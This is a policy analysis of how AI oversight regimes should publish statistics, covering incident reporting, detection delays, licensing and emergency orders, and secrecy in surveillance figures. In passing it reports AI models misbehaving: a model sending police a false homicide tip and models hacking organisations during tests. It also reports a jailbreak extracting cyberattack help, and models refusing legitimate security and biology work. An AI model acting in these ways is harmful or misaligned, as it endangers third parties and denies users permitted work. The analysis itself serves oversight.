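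On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model had been inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. Anthropic detected the tip in late September. It told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 81 days after the tip was sent. The police complained of a delay of about two months in detecting and reporting it.

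A table of reports filed on time would not have shown this delay, because SB 53's 15 days start when the developer discovers an incident. Suppose the tip had been reportable, and Anthropic had told the state on the same day as the police. The report would have been on time if Anthropic had detected the tip on or after September 22, even though most of the 81 days had passed by then. A developer with poor monitoring can therefore discover incidents late and still file every report on time.

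A regime should publish the time from event to detection separately from the time from detection to report, so that outsiders can see the delay. In this case, detection took about ten weeks and reporting took between one and two more. The regime should also separate the report to the authority from the warning to whoever was affected, since the police could have used a warning sooner than a state office could. As with takedown times, the table should include the longest delay and the share over 30 days as well as the median.

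An incident report should give the date of the first warning sign as well as the date when someone recognised the incident, since either could be called the date of detection. Anthropic's earliest hacking incidents date to April, but the company began its review of test transcripts only on July 23. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar asked whether anyone at Anthropic or its testing partner had noticed anything odd before then, such as unexpected network traffic. OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local, but the outside investigators it let in could examine only 18 days in June and July.

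Better searching can make a company's average detection delay look worse. Suppose a company's monitoring catches nine incidents, each after one day, and a search of its old logs then finds three more that are 100 days old. Its average delay rises from one day to about 26, although it now knows about more incidents. Reports should therefore list incidents found by routine monitoring and those found by searching old records in separate rows.

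Recent totals are also provisional, as they are for wiretap convictions. A count of July's incidents published on August 31 would have omitted the Philadelphia tip because nobody had found it yet, so each new report should update the counts for earlier months.

### Why the count can rise

The number of reports is the product of three quantities:

Reports = amount of use × incidents per unit of use × share of incidents reported

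In a hypothetical example, developers report 40 incidents one year and 80 the next. Any of the three quantities could have doubled.

| | First year | More use | More dangerous systems | Better reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runs (millions) | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Incidents per million runs | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Share reported | 40% | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Actual incidents | 100 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
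| Reports | 40 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

A rise in reported incidents could mean that systems have become more dangerous and the authority may need to restrict them, or that reporting has improved, which is good news. The burst of disclosures in the summer of 2026 came partly from better reporting. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began looking for incidents and found ones that were already months old.

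A denominator for use can rule out the second column only if it measures exposure to the risk. Anthropic's first review found three affected organisations in about 141,000 runs, or one per 47,000. For Anthropic's later search, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports four incidents, or one per 120 million transcripts. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mostly because the later search included so much more material.

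Neither rate measures the risk of a test that can reach the internet. The affected models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. If only 1,000 runs had such a connection, three incidents would be a rate of three per 1,000. The most useful denominator for these cases would be the number of runs with internet access, intended or not. For agents that customers use, it might be the number of tasks in which an agent could send messages, spend money or change files. The number of users or models would be a poor substitute, because one user may run a thousand agents.

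No denominator for use can reveal the share of incidents that developers report. That requires a second source.

### Crash reports for automated vehicles

The United States has a more mature reporting system for automated vehicles. Since 2021, an order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving system was on at the time or within the previous 30 seconds. The order also covers some crashes involving driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human supervises.

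NHTSA publishes a spreadsheet with a row for each report, showing when the crash happened, when and how the company learned of it, and how badly anyone was hurt. Companies can have some details withheld as confidential business information. NHTSA warns that the totals are not adjusted for miles driven, and that companies whose cars transmit data automatically will hear of more crashes. A company may therefore have few reports because it learns of fewer of its cars' crashes.

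In June 2025 NHTSA relaxed its crash-reporting requirements. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. They no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because a vehicle was towed, and they have to report minor crashes of fully automated vehicles only if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

Changes to reporting rules can distort a trend. Suppose companies filed 1,000 crash reports in the last year under an old rule, 200 of them only because a vehicle was towed, and 820 in the first year under a new rule without the towing category. Reports would seem to have fallen by 18%, but under the new definition they would have risen from 800 to 820. Outsiders can make that correction if the old data record why each crash qualified for reporting. If the regime publishes only annual totals, it would have to give the old year's figure under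 both rules.

The two dates in each row have also proved useful. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because Tesla had reported crashes several months or more after they happened. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. An AI regime could publish similar rows, but AI incidents are fewer and more distinctive, so readers may recognise a company even with its name removed.

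### Estimating unreported incidents

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, called capture-recapture, can estimate how many incidents go unreported by comparing two lists. Suppose developers report 40 incidents in a year, and journalists, victims and researchers independently find 25. Ten incidents are on both lists.

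Developers reported ten of the 25 incidents that outsiders found, or 40%. If they also reported 40% of all incidents, their 40 reports imply a total of 100:

estimated total = developers' list × independent list ÷ overlap = 40 × 25 ÷ 10 = 100

| | Found independently | Not found independently | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by developers | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Not reported by developers | 15 | 45 | 60 |
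| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The two lists contain 55 different incidents, so about 45 would be missing from both. The estimate is rough because only ten incidents appear on both lists. A standard correction for small numbers lowers the estimated total to 96, with a 95% margin of error of about 36 either way.

The bigger problem is dependence between the lists. The method assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the other. But a hack that shuts down a well-known website is hard for a developer to hide and easy for a journalist to find. Suppose the same lists contain a few conspicuous incidents and many obscure ones:

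| | Developers' list | Independent list | Both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous incidents | 16 | 10 | 8 | 20 |
| Obscure incidents | 24 | 15 | 2 | 180 |
| All incidents together | 40 | 25 | 10 | 100 |

Estimating each group separately gives 200 incidents, twice the combined figure. Conspicuous incidents account for most of the overlap, so the combined calculation makes developers look more forthcoming than they are. Splitting the lists by severity or type of victim helps correct this, though an overlap of two is far too small for a precise estimate.

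Copying between the lists has the same effect. If a researcher adds the Philadelphia tip to a database after reading Anthropic's disclosure, nobody has found it independently. Suppose five of the ten shared incidents got onto the independent list this way. Without them, the independent list has 20 incidents and the overlap is five, so the estimate rises from 100 to 160. The Hugging Face hack is a better example of an independent find. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

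The estimate will instead be too high if researchers ignore incidents that developers have already disclosed, because the two lists will then overlap too little. Neither list will include incidents that left no trace in the developer's logs and had no outside victim, so the method cannot count them.

California's anonymised totals will not give outsiders enough detail to match incidents reported by developers with those reported by the public. The state office will have confidential reports from both groups, so it could do the matching itself and publish how many incidents were reported only by developers, only by the public, and by both, split by severity. It would have to apply one definition of an incident to both sets of reports, or the overlap would mean little.

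### Figures for an incident report

The published data should identify the source of each report more precisely than "developer" or "public". Useful categories are the developer, its employees, the affected person or organisation, outside researchers, the press and other authorities. A separate column should show who first detected the incident, since a developer may file a report only after a victim complains. If victims detect most incidents first, developers' monitoring is probably weak, even if every developer reports on time.

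A regime should grade the severity of incidents on two scales, one for the harm that happened and one for the harm that could reasonably have followed. For example, a false homicide tip may waste an hour of police time or direct suspicion at an innocent person. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines incidents to include near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. It found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, so a regime that publishes severity grades should also publish its grading rules and a few examples.

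An oversight regime should publish a separate count of near misses. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends requiring developers to report them, along with incidents during training, testing and internal use. A fall in the count could mean that staff have stopped reporting near misses, not that fewer occurred. This would be the more likely explanation if the count halved while serious incidents held steady. Developers also have a reason to withhold reports, because a candid one could help someone suing the company, as Hoefer points out. GovAI proposes trying out legal protection for early reports, and a regime that does so should publish how many near misses companies report with and without it.

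The burden depends on how much work each report requires. If developers filed 2,000 near-miss reports a year and each took three hours, the work would occupy three or four people across the industry. If each required a full investigation of 200 hours, it would occupy more than 200 people. Arnold and Llerena therefore suggest light duties for a wide range of events and heavier ones for a narrow range. The regime could publish the average hours per report at each level so that outsiders can weigh them against the results.

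The most important figure to publish is the share of reports that led to action. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws require reports but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence a company must keep. A regime should separately count reports it read and closed, questions it sent back, independent investigations, warnings to other developers, and changes it ordered and later checked. A low share does not prove waste, because 50 minor reports can reveal a pattern that none of them shows alone. When a developer makes a fix, repeating the test can show whether it worked. Anthropic reran one of its hacking scenarios with newer models and found that they took harmful actions substantially less often, but still at concerning rates. The company treated the result cautiously because the models had stated each time that the environment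 was simulated.

Authorities sometimes act without an incident report. California's attorney general announced an investigation into the Hugging Face hack even though state officials thought SB 53 did not cover it. The regime should count such cases separately, because a large number would suggest that the reporting duty misses the most important incidents.

The office should also publish how many reports it judged not to qualify and which part of the definition each failed. If 30 of 35 rejected reports failed only because nobody was injured, legislators could see what a wider definition would add and roughly how much work it would cause. Developers usually won't file reports they think the law doesn't require, so the office should apply the same test to incidents it learns about from victims or the press and include those in the count.

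## Licences, release restrictions and emergency orders for AI models

No US federal law requires developers to get a licence before releasing an AI model. In June 2026, however, the government's actions led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide and OpenAI to hold back a third. The government did not publish its criteria, so outsiders have had to reconstruct both cases from company statements, leaks and senators' letters.

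### An executive order that disclaims licensing

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It directs agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency consults other officials and decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

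The order also directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help officials choose those partners. According to the order, none of this authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer that thought officials had misjudged its model could not sue under it.

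Officials finished the framework by the early August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order makes the test and the threshold classified, but not the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies in September. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers.

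Leaks have provided some of these answers. *Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) reports, citing people briefed on the framework, that it covers only closed models, whose developers do not release the model files. A covered model must also be "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but the framework does not clearly define either term. Without clear definitions, even an accurate count of reviews would be hard to interpret. If officials reviewed four models in a year, an outsider could not tell whether four models had qualified or twelve.

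### Two restrictions in June 2026

Anthropic received an export-control directive on June 12, three days after it released Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive required it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

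The government had not published the directive when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined it. But Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such a letter tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's account and Anthropic's statement together leave little doubt about what the directive required.

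The reasons for the directive are less clear, as Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. *Fable's Return and Fallout* traces the concern to Amazon researchers, who had used Fable 5 to get information about carrying out a cyberattack. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it saw had found only minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. If so, the directive did little for security, because an attacker could switch models. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, and the government had so far given the company only verbal evidence.

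Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. On June 26, OpenAI opened the model to about 20 companies. Its public statement, quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, confirms that it limited the launch at the government's request. In the statement, OpenAI says it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, but doesn't say that officials had approved each one.

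The evidence that the government approved access case by case comes from inside OpenAI. Quartz (2026) quotes a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that OpenAI executives said they sent the government a list and received feedback on it, but could not share details of how officials made their choices. These accounts are consistent, so the government probably did approve customers individually.

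| | Anthropic (Fable 5 and Mythos 5) | OpenAI (GPT-5.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Export-control letter | Informal request |
| Timing | After release | Before release |
| Who could not use the model | Foreign nationals under the letter, everyone in practice | Everyone except about 20 partners |
| Length | 18 days, or 14 for some users of Mythos 5 | 13 days |
| How it ended | Anthropic added safeguards and the government lifted the controls | The government cleared a wide release |
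| Appeal route in the order or request | None known | None known |

A table of licence decisions would probably omit OpenAI's abandoned open launch, because nobody applied for a licence or issued an order. The Center for American Progress argues that the government has created a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. OpenAI dropped its launch plan two weeks after the directive to Anthropic, which supports that argument, though no source shows that officials threatened OpenAI. An oversight regime should count every official request to delay, narrow or withdraw a model, with or without a threat, and record whether officials mentioned a legal power when they asked.

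The Anthropic case shows why a regime should publish both who an order formally covers and who it affects in practice. The directive's terms left US citizens free to use both models, but its effect was to remove a product that Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Officials could have asked the company beforehand whether it could separate foreign users from the rest, and the record should show whether they did.

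The published record should also show whether officials considered a milder measure. The restriction on Fable 5 ended after Anthropic added safeguards that block some cybersecurity questions and pass them to a less capable model. The 18-day shutdown is hard to defend as necessary if Anthropic could have added these while the model stayed online, but it may have been justified if the flaw was dangerous in the meantime. Outsiders can't tell which, because the government has not said what alternatives it considered on June 12.

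The restriction also did not end completely on June 30. Some users complained that the restored Fable 5 refused basic biology questions and restricted coding tasks more than before. A report should therefore record that the order was lifted but that some conditions continued.

The directive might also be unlawful. Mayer Brown says that treating access to a model as an export is novel, because the Commerce Department had advised since 2009 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the directive. If the customer won because the department lacked the power to issue the directive, the ruling would not settle whether it was proportionate.

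### The demand for criteria and the case for secrecy

In August, five senators sent the administration nine requests about its restrictions on AI models (Gillibrand, Schiff, Warner and colleagues, 2026, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*). They asked which standards and legal powers officials use, who decides, and how a company can present evidence or appeal. They also asked for the criteria for imposing, narrowing and lifting restrictions, and wanted these to distinguish between an isolated jailbreak, a flaw the developer can fix, and a capability too dangerous to release. One request covers model changes that officials demand informally while raising the prospect of export controls.

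The senators asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. In October, two Democratic senators were still seeking answers about industry's influence on the framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

The government has good reasons to keep parts of the test secret. If it published its hacking tasks, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. Foreign intelligence services would also learn which abilities worry American officials most. And developers would be reluctant to hand over unreleased models if the government might publish details about them.

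None of these reasons applies to how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took or whether a developer can appeal. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that the government may need to withhold some portions of the framework, but asks it to publish the standards, requirements and structure. The letter's 28 signatories include Americans for Prosperity and the Center for American Progress, which seldom agree about regulation.

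Mayer Brown suggests that once the Commerce Department knows which technical features worry it, it could also publish an export control that applies to every model with those features. Developers would then know the rule in advance, although a published threshold would be easier to evade.

Secrecy also affects developers unequally. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. People in the industry worry that companies that have not seen the rules may decide not to volunteer for a review, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). If only three developers took part in the first year, outsiders could not tell whether the others had no covered models, disliked the terms or didn't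 know them.

### What the FRONTIER Act would license and publish

Anthropic objected to the June directive but thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The US House of Representatives' proposed *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) would create such a process. As introduced, the bill would have the government license organisations that check AI developers, but developers would not need a licence for each model. Large developers would have to register, which mainly involves disclosing their owners and paying a fee.

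The bill would require every large developer to hire an auditor each year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. A developer is large if, over three years, it has more than $50 million in revenue and spends at least $1 billion on AI development. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also need a licensed independent verification organisation. At least every six months, this organisation would assess whether the framework, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

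To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for its assessments. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to revoke the licence if, for example, models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. That rule would give verifiers a reason to report weaknesses, but also to report too many. The number of recommendations would therefore be a poor measure of how dangerous a developer's models are.

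The bill would also give the Secretary of Commerce emergency powers to suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage.

The process starts with a provisional order, which the Secretary can issue on a preliminary judgement. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. The developer then has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order, but can also appoint the hearing officer. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary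 can renew it any number of times, each time with a new finding. A model could therefore stay offline for 135 days before the first renewal.

Courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. After that, a federal court in Washington could set the final order aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The order would normally remain in force during the case.

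| Decision or document | What the public must receive |
|---|---|
| Annual audit | Summary and redacted report within 30 days |
| Verifier's assessment | Summary and redacted report within 30 days |
| Refusal or revocation of a verifier's licence | Nothing specified |
| Provisional order | Nothing specified |
| Final order or renewal | Redacted text, with no deadline |
| Decision to lift an order | Redacted text, with no deadline |
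| Refusal to lift an order | Nothing specified |
| Result of a hearing | Nothing specified |

Congress would receive much more. The Secretary would send its committees a copy of every order within three days, explain within a week how each one ended, and report on the use of the power twice a year. The bill does not require anyone to publish those reports.

The most important gap concerns provisional orders. The 18-day restriction on Anthropic's models would have fitted within the 45 days that such an order can last. A decision by the Secretary to lift the order would have become public. But if the Secretary had let it lapse, the government would not have had to publish it, and courts could have reviewed it only on constitutional grounds. Customers would have noticed that the models were gone, but would have had to rely on the developer to explain why.

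The bill addresses the necessity test more fully. An order could be limited to certain users, uses or channels, and it would have to describe any fix that could remove the danger. But the Secretary could issue an order even if no such fix existed, and would not have to explain why a narrower restriction would have failed. One sentence added to the bill could require that explanation in every order.

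A verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The bill's reporting rules don't mention these referrals, though the referrals would be the best evidence of cases where the government should have acted and didn't. If verifiers made six referrals and the Secretary issued one order, the Secretary should explain why the other five didn't lead to orders.

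The verifiers' reports would also be exempt from freedom of information requests, so the public would see only the redacted versions. The developer would have to describe and justify each redaction. A federal or state official who thought a redaction too broad could ask the Under Secretary to review it, but a journalist or researcher could not. The Under Secretary could at least publish how many reviews officials requested and how many redactions failed review.

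Under the bill, the government could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the emergency process. Officials might still use export controls by citing a different reason. The June letter relied partly on the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models, so a similar letter might fall outside the bill. A count of emergency orders would then leave it out.

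A rival bill, which Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and Politico published in October, would involve a judge much earlier. According to The Next Web, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Every attempt to block a model would then produce a court case that outsiders could count. But officials who expected to lose would probably not file, for the reasons Clarke gave about surveillance applications, and might make an informal request instead.

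### Chip exports and China's registration lists

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security already publishes figures on its export licensing, which covers advanced AI chips among many other goods. Its annual reports break applications down into approved, denied and returned without action, and give an average processing time.

A report should divide applications "returned without action" by reason, because the reasons affect which approval rate is fairer. The bureau may return an application because the exporter needs no licence, left out information or asked for it back. Suppose officials approve 700 of 1,000 applications, deny 50 and return 250. The approval rate is 70% of all applications but 93% of those decided. The higher figure is fairer if most of the 250 exporters needed no licence, but the lower one is fairer if most gave up after months of questions.

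Average processing times can also mislead, because they usually cover only finished cases. If officials decide 90 easy applications in 30 days each and leave 10 hard ones open for a year, the average for decided cases is still 30 days. The report should list the age of every open application as well.

A count of approved licences can hide the conditions attached to them. In August 2025, the US government agreed to license sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. This payment does nothing to keep the chips away from a foreign army, so the condition raises doubts about the aim of the restriction.

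The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, requires generative AI services to register before launch if they could influence public opinion. It publishes lists of registered services, but not approval rates. The lists had 302 entries at the end of 2024, and each entry gives the service, company, region and date.

The lists do not include refusals, withdrawals or waiting times, so outsiders can't tell whether a regulator registered 302 of 310 applicants or 302 of 3,000. Unlike totals, though, named entries let outsiders check whether new companies appear on the list as well as established ones, and look up whether a registered service later caused harm.

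### Five applicants a year

Refusal rates are informative for chip exports, where there are many applications, but less so for the most capable AI models, which only a handful of companies build. Suppose a regulator receives five applications and refuses one. The refusal rate is 20%, but a single different decision would have made it 0% or 40%. Five approvals in a row would also be weak evidence that the regulator rarely refuses. A regulator that refuses 45% of applications on average would still have about a 5% chance of granting the next five, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05.

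Comparisons between groups are weaker still. If three of the five applicants are established companies and two are newcomers, and the regulator refuses only the newcomers, the approval rates are 100% for established companies and 0% for newcomers. That looks like clear favouritism, but a regulator that refused two applicants at random would have a one in ten chance of refusing both newcomers, because there are ten possible pairs. The newcomers' applications may also have been worse.

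A licensing regime this small should publish a reasoned summary of every case and give counts without percentages. Pooling several years would give larger numbers, but it could mix cases decided under different standards, because models and tests change quickly. A refusal in 2026 might rest on a standard that nobody uses by 2029.

A useful summary would explain what the developer wanted to do, what danger officials found, how strong the evidence was, and which milder measures they considered and why each would have failed. If officials imposed a restriction, the summary would also give its end date, the conditions for lifting it early and the way to challenge it. It is better to name the developer, since readers can guess the name when there are only five candidates, and to remove only technical details that would help an attacker.

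The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers an example to follow. When it declines to approve a drug in its present form, it sends the company a "complete response letter" that lists the problems. The agency long kept most of these letters confidential. In July 2025 it published more than 200 of them, and that September it promised to release new ones soon after sending them.

A 2015 BMJ study by Peter Lurie and other FDA staff compared 61 such letters with the companies' press releases. The press releases covered only 14% of the statements in the letters. For 13 of the 32 letters that called for a new clinical trial, no press release mentioned that request. Investors and patients who relied on the press releases without seeing the letters would have had a much more favourable picture than the FDA did.

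Similarly, most of the detailed technical account of the Anthropic case comes from Anthropic, which lost access to its market. The account may be accurate, but a published letter from the Commerce Department would let other experts check whether the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic says.

A regulator should publish its reasons for approving models as well as for refusing them, because it can also err by approving a dangerous one. Officials who know that their letters will become public may write blandly and give the real reasons by phone. Each year, an inspector could compare the published reasons for a few decisions with the internal files.

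### Figures for a licensing report

A licensing report should list withdrawn applications and what happened after each one. A developer may withdraw an application because it expects a refusal, as can happen with draft surveillance applications. It may then release a weaker version, launch in another country or keep using the model internally. A model used only internally can still be dangerous, so a withdrawal doesn't necessarily remove the risk.

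The regime should publish the conditions of each approval, because "approved" could mean a normal launch or a launch to 20 customers. On the day OpenAI's limited preview began, the government also allowed roughly 100 companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Listing both only as approvals would hide the fact that almost everyone else was still waiting. The regime should also publish the criteria for trusted partners and, where security permits, the partners' names. The Center for American Progress illustrates the risk of secrecy with a hypothetical government that secretly gives one political party early access before an election and excludes the other.

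Conditions can harm the people they are meant to protect. Gillibrand and colleagues describe how, after OpenAI's models hacked a company in July, the company had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American ones refused. If officials require a developer to block certain questions, the report should give the share of blocked questions that independent reviewers consider legitimate.

Waiting time should run from the first contact. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before the limited launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The restriction then lasted 13 days, until the wide release, which Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) dates to the second week of July. The whole process took about six weeks. The government did not cause all of that delay, since OpenAI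 was presumably still preparing the model. The report should separate the days when officials were working on a case from those when they were waiting for the developer.

The report should also say when officials considered each alternative, such as blocking a type of question, limiting the model to verified customers or monitoring for misuse, because reasons written on the day of the order deserve more trust than reasons written three months later, after a lawsuit.

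When officials renew an order, the average length of orders can understate how long the model was restricted. Three consecutive 90-day orders against one model average 90 days, but the model is offline for 270. The report should therefore give the total time under orders for each model and show when officials restored access for some users and for all. For an order still in force on the last day of the year, it should give the number of days so far.

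The regime should report results for newcomers and incumbents at every stage of the process, because a newcomer may get the same decision as a large company but wait twice as long or accept stricter conditions. Another may never apply because it has not seen the rules. The regime could publish how many companies received the criteria before applying, how many asked whether a model was covered, and how many then took part. It should also disclose which companies commented on draft rules, since an incumbent could propose a test that its own models already pass.

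Finally, for each licensed model, the regulator should list serious incidents one and two years after release, alongside a measure of exposure to the risk, as in incident reporting. An incident doesn't prove that the approval was wrong on the evidence at the time, but if officials had examined and dismissed that exact danger, they need to change their method.

Wrongful refusals are much harder to detect, because an unreleased model causes no incidents among the public. But some refused models will be released later or in another country, and competitors will release models with similar abilities. If officials refused a model because of its hacking skills, and three equally skilled models were then widely used for two years without serious harm, the officials should have to explain whether they would still refuse it.

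## Publishing figures from secret proceedings and proving them true

A regime can have good reasons to keep individual cases secret but not its statistics. The FBI could ruin an investigation by revealing that it asked a phone company about a particular customer last week, but probably not by revealing how many such requests it made last year. Many of these requests are national security letters, which need no judge's approval and demand records such as who phoned whom, but not what they said. The Department of Justice published exact counts for 2025: 7,519 requests about 1,962 Americans, excluding requests for basic subscriber details.

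### Five reasons for secrecy

| Reason for withholding | Figures it can cover | Figures it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Adversaries would learn the methods | Counts for one platform or technique | National refusals, modifications and appeals |
| Targets would be warned | Recent counts for a small area | National totals and counts for closed cases |
| Companies would lose trade secrets | A developer's sales, costs and usage | The authority's own decisions and waiting times |
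| Attackers would learn dangerous details | Test questions and ways around safeguards | How many models officials tested or restricted |
| Readers could identify people from small counts | Table cells with only a few people | Large totals and rates pooled over several years |

Jay Tabb, a senior FBI official, made the argument about methods in a court declaration that the Ninth Circuit quotes at length in *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (2023). Tabb argued that exact counts for one platform would show whether the government was watching it, what kind of data it collected there, and whether its interest was growing. Spies and terrorists could then move to a safer platform. He added that if one company published exact counts, others would want to, and adversaries could compare them. This is a serious argument against publishing counts for individual companies, but it has little force against publishing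 how often a court refuses or narrows requests across the whole country.

Published figures are most likely to warn targets in small places. Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018) point out in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* that a gang in a low-crime area might change its behaviour just from learning that a particular judge had approved some surveillance.

An AI regulator also has to protect technical details, such as the prompts that got a model to explain how to make a pathogen. The need to protect them doesn't justify hiding the procedure around the tests, and the same applies to the unpublished US framework for testing frontier models.

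### Banding and the Twitter case

Banding means publishing a range instead of an exact number. The Department of Justice reported that the number of Americans targeted for electronic surveillance in 2025 was "between zero and 499". In the same month, ODNI published an estimate of 49 Americans for a slightly wider category that also includes physical searches and surveillance of Americans abroad. The Justice Department's figure was therefore presumably no higher than 49, so the band kept almost nothing secret. But someone who read only the Justice Department's letter could not rule out a number ten times as high.

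Wide bands also hide trends. ODNI's estimates for 2023, 2024 and 2025 were 57, 59 and 49, which all fall in the same band. The figure could rise to 499 without leaving it. Narrower bands at the low end, such as 1 to 9, 10 to 19 and 20 to 49, would reveal such a rise.

US law lets companies report the secret national security demands they receive in bands of 1,000, 500, 250 or 100, depending on how much they combine categories of demand and how often they report. Every set of bands starts at zero, so a company that has received surveillance orders but no national security letters can't reveal that it received no letters. *An Empirical Analysis on the Use and Reporting of National Security Letters* (Bellon, Haller and colleagues, 2025) collected figures from 41 companies and found that the vast majority reported the lowest band. If 40 companies each report 0 to 249, their combined total could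 be anywhere from 0 to 9,960.

Twitter tried to publish more in April 2014, when it sent the FBI a draft report on the demands it had received in the second half of 2013. It wanted to give exact numbers, including any zeros, and ranges as narrow as 1 to 24. The FBI replied that these details were classified. It would let Twitter write that the demands affected only an "infinitesimally small percentage" of its users, but not give the actual number.

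Twitter sued in October 2014. The trial judge first found the government's explanation inadequate, then accepted it after reading more detailed classified declarations. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld that decision in March 2023. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024, according to SCOTUSblog's *X Corp. v. Garland*, which uses Twitter's new name.

The appeals court applied strict scrutiny. Like the necessity step of proportionality, it requires the government to use a less restrictive alternative if one would work as well. Two judges wrote that their conclusion depended mainly on classified material. One of Twitter's lawyers had passed the background check for a security clearance, but the government refused to show him the files because he had no "need to know". A third judge, Lawrence VanDyke, agreed with the result but thought the unclassified declarations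 were enough to reach it.

The FBI argued publicly that even a zero could be sensitive because it might show adversaries where they were safe. This is less convincing for old figures. By March 2023 the numbers were more than nine years old, and a zero for 2013 would be a poor guide to which platform was safe ten years later. The trial judge accepted that old totals could still cause harm, but the detailed reasons are classified. The digital rights group EFF called the appeals ruling "a new low in judicial deference". It also objects that the court treated a ban on publishing numbers that companies receive confidentially from the government as less dangerous than ordinary censorship. A government might use the same reasoning to stop an AI company from publishing how many confidential orders it had received.

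### Delay, grouping and redacted decisions

Delaying publication protects ongoing investigations. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, accepted in *Reforming ECPA's Secret Docket* (2012) that some temporary secrecy is reasonable and necessary, but complained that surveillance orders stay secret long after the investigations end. Courts often forget to unseal them. When Bellon and colleagues counted, companies had published only 0.3% of the national security letters issued from 2015 to 2020, partly because a company that is free to publish a letter can choose not to.

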